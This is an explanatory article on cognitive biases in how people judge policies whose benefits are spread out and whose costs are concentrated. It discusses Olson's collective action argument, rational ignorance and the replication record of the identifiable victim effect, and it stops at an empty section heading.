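# Cognitive biases in judging policies with spread-out benefits and concentrated costs

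## What is the tradeoff, and what would count as misjudging it?

Many policies and technologies bring a small gain to many people and a large loss to a few. When a government removes a tariff, for example, shoppers pay slightly less and a factory may close. The shoppers receive a spread-out, or diffuse, benefit, and the factory's workers bear a concentrated cost. People often strongly oppose such changes even when the total gains exceed the total losses. Psychologists and economists have proposed that part of this opposition comes from cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors in how people judge the tradeoff. Other researchers think much of it involves no error, because the losers are better organised, or because people have fair reasons to doubt the promised gains or to worry about those who lose most.

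### A worked example

Suppose a reform gives 1,000,000 people $50 a year each and costs 2,000 workers $15,000 a year each. The gains come to $50 million a year and the losses to $30 million, for a net gain of $20 million. Winners outnumber losers by 500 to 1, but each loser loses 300 times what each winner gains. Fifty dollars a year is about a dollar a week, which many households would not notice. If each winner gave up $30 a year, the workers could be fully compensated and each winner would still gain $20. Without that compensation, the reform leaves 2,000 people much worse off, and philosophers and economists dispute whether adding up gains and losses is then the right way to judge it.

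Some policies do the reverse, giving a few people a large benefit at a small cost to everybody else. The US sugar program, in its present form since 1981, limits imports and supports the domestic price. According to GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the program brings producers $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year. That averages roughly $100,000 to $190,000 for each of about 14,000 sugar farms, though the amount varies widely, since the largest 1 percent of farms planted a quarter of the acreage. Higher food prices cost consumers about $3 to $10 per person a year. Sugar users as a whole, including food manufacturers, lose more than producers gain, and the net cost to the economy is around $1 billion a year.

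Repealing the scheme would therefore resemble the reform in the worked example. In July 2025 Congress instead raised the support rate for raw cane sugar from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound, with a similar rise for beet sugar. The US Department of Agriculture described this as the first meaningful increase in 40 years.

### Losers who organise and winners who do not

One explanation for the scheme's survival doesn't require any bias. It comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* examined why some groups with a common interest organise and others never do. Whatever a lobby wins for a group goes to every member, including those who gave nothing. According to Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), someone who acts for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, and someone who acts for a group of a million gets a millionth.

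Suppose a $100 campaign donation shifts the reform's chance of passing by one in ten thousand. A donation in favour is then worth $5,000 a year to the winners as a group, but only half a cent to the winner who made it. A donation against is worth $1.50 to the worker who made it, which is 300 times as much but still far less than $100, so a purely self-interested worker would not donate either. The 2,000 workers are a large group by Olson's standards, and a concentrated cost alone does not make people organise.

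According to Olson, large groups need selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that reach individuals according to whether they contribute. A union has one if it can make membership a condition of the job. Olson observed in *How Bright are the Northern Lights?* that workers in one enterprise are already together and often know each other, while consumers shop in too many scattered places for anything similar to work. Sugar growers also have existing organisations to build on. GAO found that at least 11 of the 13 processors that received marketing allocations in 2022 were co-operatives or had owners who also owned sugar farms, and American farm organisations collect some of their dues through co-operatives.

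Giberson (2010) points out that writers often credit Olson with the slogan "concentrated benefits and dispersed costs", although his book is mainly about how interest groups form. The slogan still fits many cases. In one that Giberson relays, a football team put together a $4 million campaign for public money to build a stadium, while opponents raised $20,000.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He developed the scheme most fully in the concluding chapter of a 1980 book he edited, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The table shows his four kinds of politics, with examples from the teaching handout *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

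| | Concentrated benefits | Spread-out benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
| **Spread-out costs** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (increases in welfare) |

The sugar scheme is client politics. The worked example is entrepreneurial politics, so called because the reform needs a politician or campaigner to champion winners who have not organised. Clean air is the standard case. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, which shows that reformers can sometimes overcome organised losers. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, explains that Olson's argument predicts the opposite: lawmakers should neglect clean air because it benefits each citizen only slightly, while regulation costs a few companies a great deal. Contemporary Thinkers'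 *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* calls entrepreneurial politics an unexpectedly powerful force between 1966 and 1994.

One weakness of Wilson's categories is that politics partly decides where costs and benefits fall. For example, a government can compensate the 2,000 workers out of general taxation, which turns a concentrated cost into a spread-out one. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* replaces the categories with a simpler division between organised and unorganised groups.

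All of this concerns lobbying rather than public opinion. The same chapter reports that about 80 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger background checks on people who buy guns at gun shows, and that Congress several times defeated the proposal, which the well-organised National Rifle Association opposed. Public misjudgement cannot explain such a defeat, because the public was in favour. The claim about bias applies when people who have considered a policy oppose it, or support it less than its effects warrant.

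### Rational ignorance

Few people consider most policies, and they have a good reason not to. Downs argued in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957) that a citizen should gather political information only as long as the expected return exceeds the cost. The return is the gain from having the better party in office, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the election. If that chance is one in a million, a winner in the worked example who studies the reform in order to vote well can expect a return of 0.005 cents a year, and one of the workers can expect 1.5 cents. Economists call the result rational ignorance. Olson treated it as a case of the logic that keeps large groups from organising, since the citizen bears the whole cost of becoming informed and receives a tiny share of the benefit.

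However, ignorance is not spread evenly across the two sides. Downs noted that everybody picks up some "free" information, from colleagues or from a newspaper in a barber's shop. The workers will hear about the reform at work without looking for it. Most other people will hear about it from the news. Olson argued that people follow the news largely for entertainment, which is why it has many human-interest stories and little quantitative analysis. A factory closing makes a better story than a gain of a dollar a week. Someone who weighs everything they have heard without bias may still oppose the reform, because they have heard mostly about the losses.

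Lobbies can also exploit voters' ignorance. Downs expected specialists in persuasion to appear wherever voters lack information, and to present policies that benefit themselves as good for the public. Olson added that much redistribution in democracies happens implicitly, through prices and rules, where few people see it. One defender of the 2025 sugar increase told NOTUS that it cost taxpayers nothing (*Republicans Are All About MAHA — And Propping Up the Sugar Industry*). That can be true of the federal budget even if shoppers pay more.

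None of this rules out bias, and it may even allow more of it. Econlib's *Public Choice* describes a suggestion by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, among others, that people vote because it is an easy way to express a preference, like cheering for a sports team. If so, a voter who misjudges the reform loses almost nothing by it and has less reason to correct the mistake than a shopper who loses money on a bad purchase.

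Researchers cannot tell from a poll whether people oppose a policy out of ignorance or bias, so experimenters usually give participants the numbers. If people who know and believe the figures still give the $50 million less weight than it warrants, ignorance alone cannot explain their judgment.

### Three proposed biases

**Identifiable victims.** The identifiable victim effect is a proposed tendency to help a specific, known victim more than unknown or statistical ones. Statistical victims are known only as a number or a probability, such as the people a safety rule will save next year. In the worked example, the workers have names and a workplace, and a reporter can interview them. If a reform will save lives, nobody can say whose. The people it would save are also badly placed to lobby for it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot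 organise because they do not yet know who they are.

**Neglect of spread-out benefits.** People may give a spread-out benefit less weight than its total size warrants, or fail to notice it. Someone might dismiss a $50 gain as trivial without multiplying it by the million people who receive it. They might also miss the gain because it arrives indirectly, as when a tariff cut lowers the price of a product that uses the imported good. In *The Political Psychology of Redistribution*, McCaffery and Baron (2005) describe a more general habit that could produce this neglect. They call it the isolation effect, in which people concentrate on the problem in front of them and leave out relevant information outside it.

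**Status quo bias** is a preference for an option because it is the existing one, beyond what its merits or the costs of switching justify. If the reform had been in force for years, repealing it would take $50 from each of a million people and give 2,000 workers $15,000 each. Someone who opposes both the reform and its repeal cannot be relying only on the balance of gains and losses, because repeal reverses that balance. Opposing both can still be reasonable, for example when the effects of any change are uncertain.

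### What a test of bias needs

*The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) reserves the word "bias" for systematic departures from a standard, as distinct from random error. Researchers have to justify that standard separately from what people do, or else whatever people do will look correct.

Some judgments can be checked against a true answer, such as how much a tariff adds to the price of sugar, even if economists can only estimate it. Whether a government should adopt a reform is a different kind of question because, as Baron notes, the right answer to a decision usually depends on the decision maker's values. In the worked example, anyone who counts a dollar of the workers' losses as more than about 1.67 dollars of the winners' gains will reject the reform, and no fact about the reform shows that weight to be wrong.

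Researchers therefore often test for consistency. Baron gives the example of a person who puts the probability that X will win a competition at 0.6 and the probability that Y will win at 0.7. An observer can tell that those numbers cannot both be right without knowing anything about X or Y. McCaffery and Baron applied the same idea to taxes, taking no position on how much redistribution is right. They found that people preferred more redistribution when a question expressed taxes in percentages than when it used dollars, although such a purely formal change should make no difference. This method can show that the wording affected people's answers, but not which of the answers was mistaken.

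A good test also changes only the feature suspected of causing the bias. In the worked example, the workers are fewer and easier to identify than the winners, each has far more at stake, and they lose while the winners gain. Any of these differences could explain sympathy for the workers. To test for an identifiable victim effect, an experimenter would keep the 2,000 workers and the $15,000 fixed and randomly assign participants to read either a plain description or one that also introduces a particular worker. If participants who read about the particular worker support the reform less, the introduction caused the difference.

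Even then the cause may not be a bias. Participants may learn from the description of one worker, for instance, that people in that town are unlikely to find other jobs, in which case it is sensible for them to expect larger losses. They may also doubt that the $50 will reach anyone. A careful experimenter asks participants how large they believed the gains and losses would be, or gives both groups the same facts. Many disputes about these biases are about whether a study did this.

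### Reading the results

Suppose participants in this experiment rate the reform from 0 to 100. The group given the plain description averages 50, and the group that met the worker averages 45. In each group, the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers scatter around the average, is 25 points. Researchers can express the 5-point difference between the groups in several ways.

Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, here 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2 the groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen person from the plain group would rate the reform above a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 56 times in 100.

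The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two things go together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with which group they are in, here about 1 percent.

Partial eta squared is a similar share for experiments that vary several factors at once. It is the variation that one factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor in the experiment explains. With a single factor and two groups, it equals r squared. So a d of 0.2, an r of 0.1 and a partial eta squared of 0.01 can all describe the same modest result.

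Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that do not. Journals have traditionally preferred "statistically significant" results, meaning differences so large that chance alone would produce them less than one time in twenty. With 50 people in each group, a difference must reach a d of about 0.4 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, only about one such study in six will reach that threshold, and every one that does will report an effect at least twice its real size. Averaging the published studies in a meta-analysis does not remove the exaggeration, because the average still leaves out the unpublished ones.

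Pre-registration is a partial remedy. Researchers publish their hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis before they collect data, so they cannot try several analyses and report whichever one worked, and other people can see that the study exists even if it finds nothing. Repeating an earlier study this way, called a pre-registered replication, gives much better evidence on whether an effect is real and how large it is. It does not help researchers choose the standard for what counts as misjudgment, so a team can replicate a difference that was never an error.

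## Do people care more about identifiable victims than statistical ones?

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the death of a particular person evokes anxiety, guilt, awe and a sense of responsibility, but that "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". Psychologists turned this observation into a hypothesis, the identifiable victim effect. Their usual example is Jessica McClure, a small child who received more than $700,000 from the public after she fell into a well in Texas in 1987. Small and Loewenstein (2003) suggest in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

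Stories like this are weak evidence of a general tendency, because people remember the appeals that raised a lot of money and forget the ones that also featured an identified child but raised little. Researchers have therefore run experiments, mostly on charitable giving, where generosity is easy to measure. Giving $5 to a charity differs from judging a tariff, so whether stories about individuals change views on policy is a separate question.

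### Four comparisons under one name

Researchers have used the term "identifiable victim effect" for at least four comparisons. The narrowest is between victims who have already been determined and victims who have not. If a charity has chosen a family to house, the beneficiary is determined, even if the charity never tells donors which family it chose. Other experiments compare victims who have a name, an age and a photograph with anonymous ones. Some compare one victim with several, and researchers call a preference for the single victim the singularity effect. Others compare a vivid story with bare figures.

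Real appeals usually combine all of these. If a photograph of one hungry child raises more money than a paragraph about famine, the cause could be the photograph, the story, the name or the focus on a single child. In the worked example, the 2,000 workers are identifiable, but there are a lot of them. If identification increases sympathy only for a single victim, knowing who the workers are will not increase sympathy for them unless somebody tells the story of one of them.

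### The founding experiments

Small and Loewenstein wanted to test the effect of identification without revealing anything about the victim, since even a first name might make some people feel closer to the person. In their laboratory experiment, Carnegie Mellon University students each received $10 in tokens, then drew cards that let half of them keep the money and made the rest return it. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, and both stayed anonymous. Some drew the other student's number before deciding how much to share, and others drew it afterwards.

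The 39 students who already had a number gave $3.42 on average, and the 37 who did not gave $2.12. A very slight change in procedure thus produced an effect size (d) of about 0.6. Similar proportions of the two groups gave nothing, so the difference came from how much the givers gave. One weakness is that the experimenters assigned whole sessions to a condition. If one session happened to be generous for some other reason, all its members would have raised the average for the same condition.

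The second experiment took place in public places around Pittsburgh, including the airport and shopping centres. The 234 participants each earned $5 for an unrelated survey and then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for needy families. The letter described four families on the waiting list, and its two versions differed in whether Habitat had already decided which family would get the next house. Donations averaged $2.93 when Habitat had decided and $2.33 when it had not, an effect size (d) of about 0.26. The p-value was 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

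Donors might reasonably trust a charity more once it has picked a family. Small and Loewenstein checked this by showing the letters to 42 other students, who rated the two versions nearly the same on how likely the money was to build a house and how needy the family would be. However, a sample of 42 would miss a modest difference in trust.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, told participants much more about the victims. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would contribute to save either one sick child or eight. The treatment cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases, and in the group version either all eight children would receive it or none would. The table shows the average answers in shekels.

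| What participants learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who the children were | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Details seemed to increase giving to a single child but not to a group. But only the photographed child received significantly more than the anonymous one, and the answers varied widely. The figure of 26 gives an idea of how far these averages could move by chance, since there is no obvious reason why learning that a child is two years old should nearly halve people's generosity.

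A second experiment with 112 students showed a similar pattern. The photographed child received 53 shekels and the anonymous child 36, while the photographed group received 30 and the anonymous group 45. The donations in both experiments were hypothetical. In a third experiment, 78 students could donate real money, including ten shekels they had just earned. They gave 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to a group of eight identified children. This experiment had no anonymous victims, so it tested the effect of the number of victims, not of identification. Kogut and Ritov also used real contributions in a companion article from the same year, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, and one identified child again received more than an identified group.

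*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) provides some of the most widely cited evidence. Experimenters paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to complete a survey about technology, then handed them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing severe hunger, and promised that any donation would go to her. The other gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. In the first study, which had 121 participants, people who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while those who read the figures gave $1.17.

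Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In this group, the gap nearly closed because donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations to the statistical victims stayed about the same, at $1.26.

Perhaps participants took the lesson as a hint that they ought to give Rokia less. Small and colleagues tested this with 99 more people, some of whom read a reworded lesson saying that people react less strongly to statistics. The rewording made no significant difference. In another study, with 159 people, Rokia's story alone raised $2.38, the figures alone $1.14, and the two together $1.43. In the last study, which used no lesson or added figures, some participants did arithmetic problems before reading the letter, and others wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic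 gave Rokia significantly less, but the exercises had no significant effect on giving to statistical victims.

Small and colleagues argued that there is no correct amount to give, so the bias consists only in caring inconsistently. They did not claim that people give too much to identifiable victims or too little to statistical ones. They added that the inconsistency might do some good, because people who never felt moved by a victim like Baby Jessica might give less in total.

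It is also unclear what these studies tested. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) lists several differences between the two letters. Only Rokia's letter had a picture and explained how a donation would help. It also told a story about a child, while the other letter listed facts and included adults. A donor who wants to know where the money goes has a sensible reason to prefer Rokia's letter, whether or not identification matters.

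### Why might identification matter?

Most explanations start from emotion. A particular person in trouble may cause sympathy or distress before the donor has deliberated, while figures about millions of people do not. In Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, participants rated their distress at 5.3 out of 7 for the photographed child, 4.0 for the anonymous child and 4.4 for either group. Participants who reported more distress also offered somewhat more money (r = 0.30).

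Other results fit this account less well. Small and colleagues found no significant difference in feelings between people who read about Rokia and people who read the figures, though feelings correlated more strongly with donations among those who read about Rokia without the lesson. Small and Loewenstein also found no significant difference in sympathy in their follow-up survey, and concluded that their studies provided no evidence about the mechanism.

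Emotion alone does not explain why one child would attract more help than eight. Kogut and Ritov proposed that people see a single person as a more psychologically coherent unit than a group. They cite earlier research in which people judged individuals faster and more confidently than groups, and a study in which doctors were more willing to order an extra test for an individual patient than for a group of patients. If this is right, a group whose members belong together should attract more help. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a study of how charts affect donors, cites some support for this from earlier work, in which victims presented as a family received more than the same victims presented as separate individuals.

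A donor may also feel more responsible for a particular child than for an unknown one. The psychologists Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström reported in 2015 that perceived responsibility accounted for the effect in their data.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, compared four possible causes. Identified victims are more vivid. They are certain to suffer without help, so people may see a rescue as preventing a loss, which they may weigh more heavily than a gain of the same size. People also judge identified victims after the event, when it is easier to assign blame. Finally, identified victims make up their entire reference group, the set of people among whom the harm falls, so rescuing Jessica saved one child out of one. Small and Loewenstein report that only this fourth explanation received strong support.

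The reference group can matter even when nobody knows who the victims are. A disease that kills 100 people in a community of 100 seems a calamity, while 100 deaths spread across a country seem much less disturbing. Similarly, the 2,000 workers might be half the wage earners in one town and a tiny fraction of the national workforce, and sympathy for them could depend on which figure a news report gives. This would be a reaction to proportions rather than to Schelling's contrast between a person and a statistic. Kogut and Ritov kept the proportion constant by having the treatment save everybody or nobody, so differences in proportion cannot explain their results.

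### What larger studies found

Several of the original experiments had only about 30 people in each condition, so only an effect size (d) of about 0.5 or more would have been statistically significant. Later researchers used much larger samples.

For *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) worked with a charity that wrote to 25,797 previous donors. Some letters described one identifiable victim and others described a statistical victim. The letters about an identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations.

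Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), combined 41 results and found an average r of 0.05. The effect was statistically significant but small, equivalent to a d of about 0.1. In the Rokia experiment, a d of 0.1 would have been a difference of about 20 cents, but Small and colleagues observed a difference of $1.66. The largest studies in the meta-analysis had effects closest to zero, including one with 12,802 participants and an r of 0.004.

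Publication bias produces this pattern. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the collection by averaging the results of several statistical models, only some of which assumed publication bias. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, and their estimate of r fell to 0.002. Their Bayes factor was 14.93 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were about 15 times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of an effect at about 6 percent. Both figures depend on how large an effect the researchers assumed there might be, so a very small effect is still possible.

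The same three researchers tried to replicate the Rokia study. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. They estimated a partial eta squared of 0.000, with an upper limit of 0.003 (a d of about 0.11), compared with the 0.06 that Small and colleagues had reported.

In 2019 another team ran a pre-registered replication of Kogut and Ritov's second experiment. They analyzed responses from 1,835 Americans, compared with 112 Israeli students in the original. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and decided how much of it to donate towards treating one sick child or eight. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a detectable difference to donations. The interaction between the two, which was Kogut and Ritov's main finding, had an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.062 in the original and 0.001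 in the replication.

The team had also added groups of its own, in which the children had either American or Russian names and nationalities. Participants offered less to the Russian children than to the American ones (d = 0.24), so the experiment could detect a small effect. But offers were capped at $5. They averaged about $3, and in one condition 36 percent of participants offered the full amount, so people who would have given more to one child than to another had no way to show it.

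In their second experiment, Hart and colleagues removed the differences they had found between the Rokia letters. They had 1,085 Americans read an appeal about hunger in Kenya. One version was about Rokia, and the other replaced her name with "girls across the East African country of Kenya", with the wording otherwise unchanged. The appeal came with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. Neither the number of victims nor the picture significantly affected participants' feelings, their willingness to volunteer, or how much of a possible $50 prize they said they would donate. An earlier experiment with 924 people, on mothers in poverty, also found no difference between one woman, five women and statistics about millions.

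*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with nearly 8,000 participants in total, all with hypothetical donations. In the first, people read a request for Christmas presents for 20 poor children at a kindergarten. Those who also saw a photograph of one of the children offered an average of $64, and those who did not offered $73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second study added a short story about a four-year-old called Laura. This raised distress but did not significantly raise donations. Donations varied so widely, however, that the study could have missed a real increase of $20 or $30.

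Moche and colleagues then tried to produce the effect. In a study of 1,500 people, some participants pictured in detail a child who had hoped for a present and received none. Their distress rose from 3.9 to as much as 4.9 on a seven-point scale, as the theory requires, but their donations did not change. Emotion was still relevant to giving, because people who rated their feelings before deciding on a donation offered $60, compared with $46 from people who decided first.

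The fourth study used a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of cancer, an appeal that had produced the effect before. This time the letter reduced donations from $71 to $56, perhaps because nobody could help her any more. In all of these studies the money would go to 20 children rather than the one in the story, so the studies tested whether a poster child raises money for a group, whereas Rokia's readers had believed they were helping Rokia herself.

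In July 2026, a team at VU Amsterdam led by René Bekkers published a broader review of which findings about charitable giving hold up when other people test them again. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that about 60 percent of replications reached the same conclusion as the original study, and that fewer than 1 percent of publications in the field were replications. The effects of directly asking people for money and of matching their donations held up. The identifiable victim effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

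Saeri and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which combined 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies and more than two million participants. They listed emphasising individual beneficiaries among the methods with the most robust evidence. But a review of reviews is affected by any publication bias in the original reviews, and the reanalysis by Maier and colleagues suggests that this bias matters a great deal here. Bekkers and colleagues also warn about meta-analyses in this field, since repeat studies tend to find smaller effects than the first ones.

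### Could the effect survive under some conditions?

Defenders of the effect can point out that many of the studies that failed to find it used imaginary money. People may be less emotionally engaged when nothing is at stake, as Small and Loewenstein noted about their own follow-up survey. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* let participants donate part of their actual payment for a similar reason. The objection is fair when Moche and colleagues' study is treated as a test of the Rokia result, which came from real cash. It does not explain why Kogut and Ritov's second experiment failed to replicate, because the original was hypothetical too. It also does not apply to Lesner and Rasmussen's study, in which donors were deciding about their own money. Those donors already supported the charity, however, and people with a settled habit of giving might respond less to any particular letter.

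Online samples raise a different problem because, as Hart and colleagues acknowledge, people taking a survey at home may be distracted, and distraction can lower sympathy. But participants in their first experiment reported stronger feelings about Americans in need than about Kenyans, so they were paying enough attention to respond to other features of the appeal.

Culture might also play a part. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, compared Bedouin and Western Israeli participants and found that people from collectivist cultures, which emphasise interdependence, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight. This cannot easily explain the failures in the United States, which psychologists usually class as individualist.

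Weak identification of the victims probably does not explain why later researchers failed to find an effect. Moche and colleagues raised this possibility about their own first study, which used only a photograph. In their later studies they used stories and mental imagery, confirmed that distress had risen, and still found no increase in donations. The explanation also fits poorly with the founding evidence, in which Small and Loewenstein reported an effect when the only difference was whether a charity had already chosen a family. If such a small change can produce the effect, a name, a photograph and a life story should easily produce it too.

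A more promising defence is that the effect exists only in certain circumstances. Lee and Feeley found it mainly in appeals about a single victim, and in studies with features such as a photographed child living in poverty, a victim who bears little blame and a request for money. Hart and colleagues' second experiment included a condition with nearly all of these features and found no effect there. Conditions that researchers pick out after seeing the results also need a fresh test, because if enough subgroups are searched, some will look reliable by chance.

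According to *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, identifying victims can reduce help when donors can blame them for their situation. An average effect close to zero could then combine increases in some cases with decreases in others. Blame would matter for the laid-off workers, since some people might think they should have retrained or moved. But it is a poor explanation for the failed replications, which mostly concerned sick or hungry children.

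Mood may also explain why the effect appears in some studies but not others. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, put participants in a good or bad mood before asking them to donate. Only those in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones. A second study, which measured people's existing moods, gave a similar result. If other researchers can replicate these results, the effect would be much less general than Schelling's remark suggests.

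Most of these studies could still have missed a very small effect. A simple two-group experiment needs about 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an r of 0.05, more than any of the individual online experiments had. The study of 12,802 people was large enough, and its result of 0.004 is hard to reconcile with a true value of 0.05, at least for the kind of appeal it tested.

None of these replications repeated Small and Loewenstein's comparison between a victim who has already been chosen and one who has not, which is the comparison closest to the policy problem. The workers at a factory that is about to close are already determined, while the people a safety rule will save next year are not. The direct evidence that this difference matters is a laboratory game with 76 decisions and a field experiment whose result barely reached statistical significance.

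## Do stories about individuals change views on policy?

The failed replications on charitable giving do not settle this question, because donors decide whether to give their own money to a particular person, while voters judging a tariff decide what the government should do for many people, usually with other people's money. Supporting a policy in a survey costs nothing, so a story that fails to persuade someone to donate $5 might still change their answer. But the story might also lead them to think that the person should have saved more or moved to another town, and they may then see no reason for the government to help. Both sides can also tell stories. Opponents of a tariff cut can feature a factory worker, and supporters can feature a small business owner who needs the imported parts.

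### One person or the general problem

Political scientists call news about a particular person or event "episodic" and news about trends and background "thematic". Shanto Iyengar compared the two in experiments on topics such as crime, poverty and unemployment, published between 1987 and 1991. Viewers of thematic reports on poverty tended to hold society responsible, while viewers of reports on particular poor people were more inclined to blame the poor. Many politicians expected the opposite. Ronald Reagan complained about television networks interviewing "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job, because he assumed that such interviews made viewers blame the president.

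Iyengar's evidence had several weaknesses. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, note that the poverty results went in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, add that Iyengar used real television reports, which differed in many ways besides whether they showed an individual. He also relied mainly on correlations to link viewers' ideas about responsibility to their opinions of policies and leaders.

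In *Framing Persuasive Appeals*, Gross (2008) had people read newspaper columns against mandatory minimum sentences, which stop judges from giving shorter prison terms. Some columns told the story of a woman who had received a harsh sentence, and others made the general case. The woman's story stirred more emotion, and readers who felt sympathy and pity for her were more opposed to the policy. After Gross accounted for the effect of these emotions, however, the general column was more persuasive. The story may have persuaded people through sympathy but given them fewer reasons. This is uncertain because Gross did not assign readers to feel pity, and people who already disliked these sentences may have pitied her more.

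In a study by Springer and Harwood, 197 students read an article. A control group read about bees, and the rest read about abolishing Social Security, the US public pension. In two versions of the Social Security article, a retiree argued for abolition. One was a 73-year-old chief executive, and the other was a 65-year-old whose memory problems had forced him to stop working. Students who read about a retiree favoured abolition more than those who read general arguments and statistics. Retirees are among the people who would lose most from abolition, so a story about someone on the losing side does not always reduce support for a policy.

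Ostfeld and Mutz came closer to testing what happens when a news story names a policy's losers. In 2009, they had 742 white American adults read about a proposal to deport immigrants who had entered the country illegally, which would send the immigrants in the story back to a military dictatorship. One version called them "the Lina family" and the other left them anonymous, but the wording was otherwise almost identical. The experimenters also varied how similar the immigrants seemed to the readers. Some readers saw light-skinned people eating onion rings at a diner, and others saw dark-skinned people eating goat meat in an ethnic food market.

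Naming the family made no significant difference to opinions on immigration policy overall. It seemed to increase support for immigration when the family resembled the reader and to reduce it when the family did not. Ostfeld and Mutz reported this interaction as significant, but their test statistic (F = 3.41) gives a p-value of about 0.065 unless one counts only differences in the predicted direction. The evidence for it was somewhat stronger when they adjusted for party and education. Readers also blamed the immigrants less when the story named a family, the opposite of what Iyengar's account predicts. A surname reveals little about a person, though, so a fuller story might have had more effect.

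Stories can also change people's factual beliefs. Springer and Harwood describe research by Brosius and Bathelt in which participants seemed to judge public opinion by counting the people quoted on each side, even when the report gave overall figures. Similarly, someone who reads interviews with three laid-off workers might overestimate how many jobs a tariff cut will destroy.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

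On 2 September 2015, a three-year-old Syrian boy called Alan Kurdi drowned when a small boat capsized on its way from Turkey to Greece. Newspapers around the world printed a photograph of his body on the beach. In April that year, about 1,200 people had drowned in the Mediterranean within a week.

By chance, interviewers for the European Social Survey were working in Portugal at the time of both disasters. Heizler and Israeli (2021), in *The identifiable victim effect and public opinion toward immigration*, used the survey to compare opinion before and after each one. They found that opposition to immigration fell after Kurdi's death but not after the April drownings. Opposition returned to its earlier level after a little over a month.

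Heizler and Israeli (2024), in *Does a Tragic Event Affect Different Aspects of Attitudes toward Immigration?*, compared 231 people interviewed in the twelve weeks before Kurdi's death with 251 interviewed in the month after it. Opposition to admitting immigrants was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the later group, about the difference expected from seven extra years of education. The later group was also less reluctant to have an immigrant as a boss or an in-law, but about as likely to believe that immigrants take jobs, worsen crime or harm the economy. People seem to have become more willing to accept immigrants without expecting immigration to do less harm.

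Kurdi's death may not have caused all of this. Only about 40 of the later interviews took place in the first half of September, and there was other refugee news that month, including Germany's decision to admit thousands of people stranded in Hungary. Heizler and Israeli found no similar shift around an arbitrary date in June, which makes ordinary drift in opinion a less likely explanation but does not rule out other September news. The two disasters also differed in ways other than whether the victims were identified. Kurdi was a small child, and the photograph was shocking in itself, so a picture of an unnamed child might have had the same effect.

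People's responses also depended on their politics. Heizler and Israeli cite a study by Sohlberg and colleagues in which the photograph increased support for admitting refugees in September, but by October reactions depended on whether people were on the left or the right. *Visual Portrayals of People in Need*, which tested 25 news photographs on more than 4,500 people in Sweden, the United States and Britain, also found that the effect of refugee images depended strongly on ideology. Even a month-long change could matter, though, if a government makes its decision during that month.

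### Imagining oneself as a refugee

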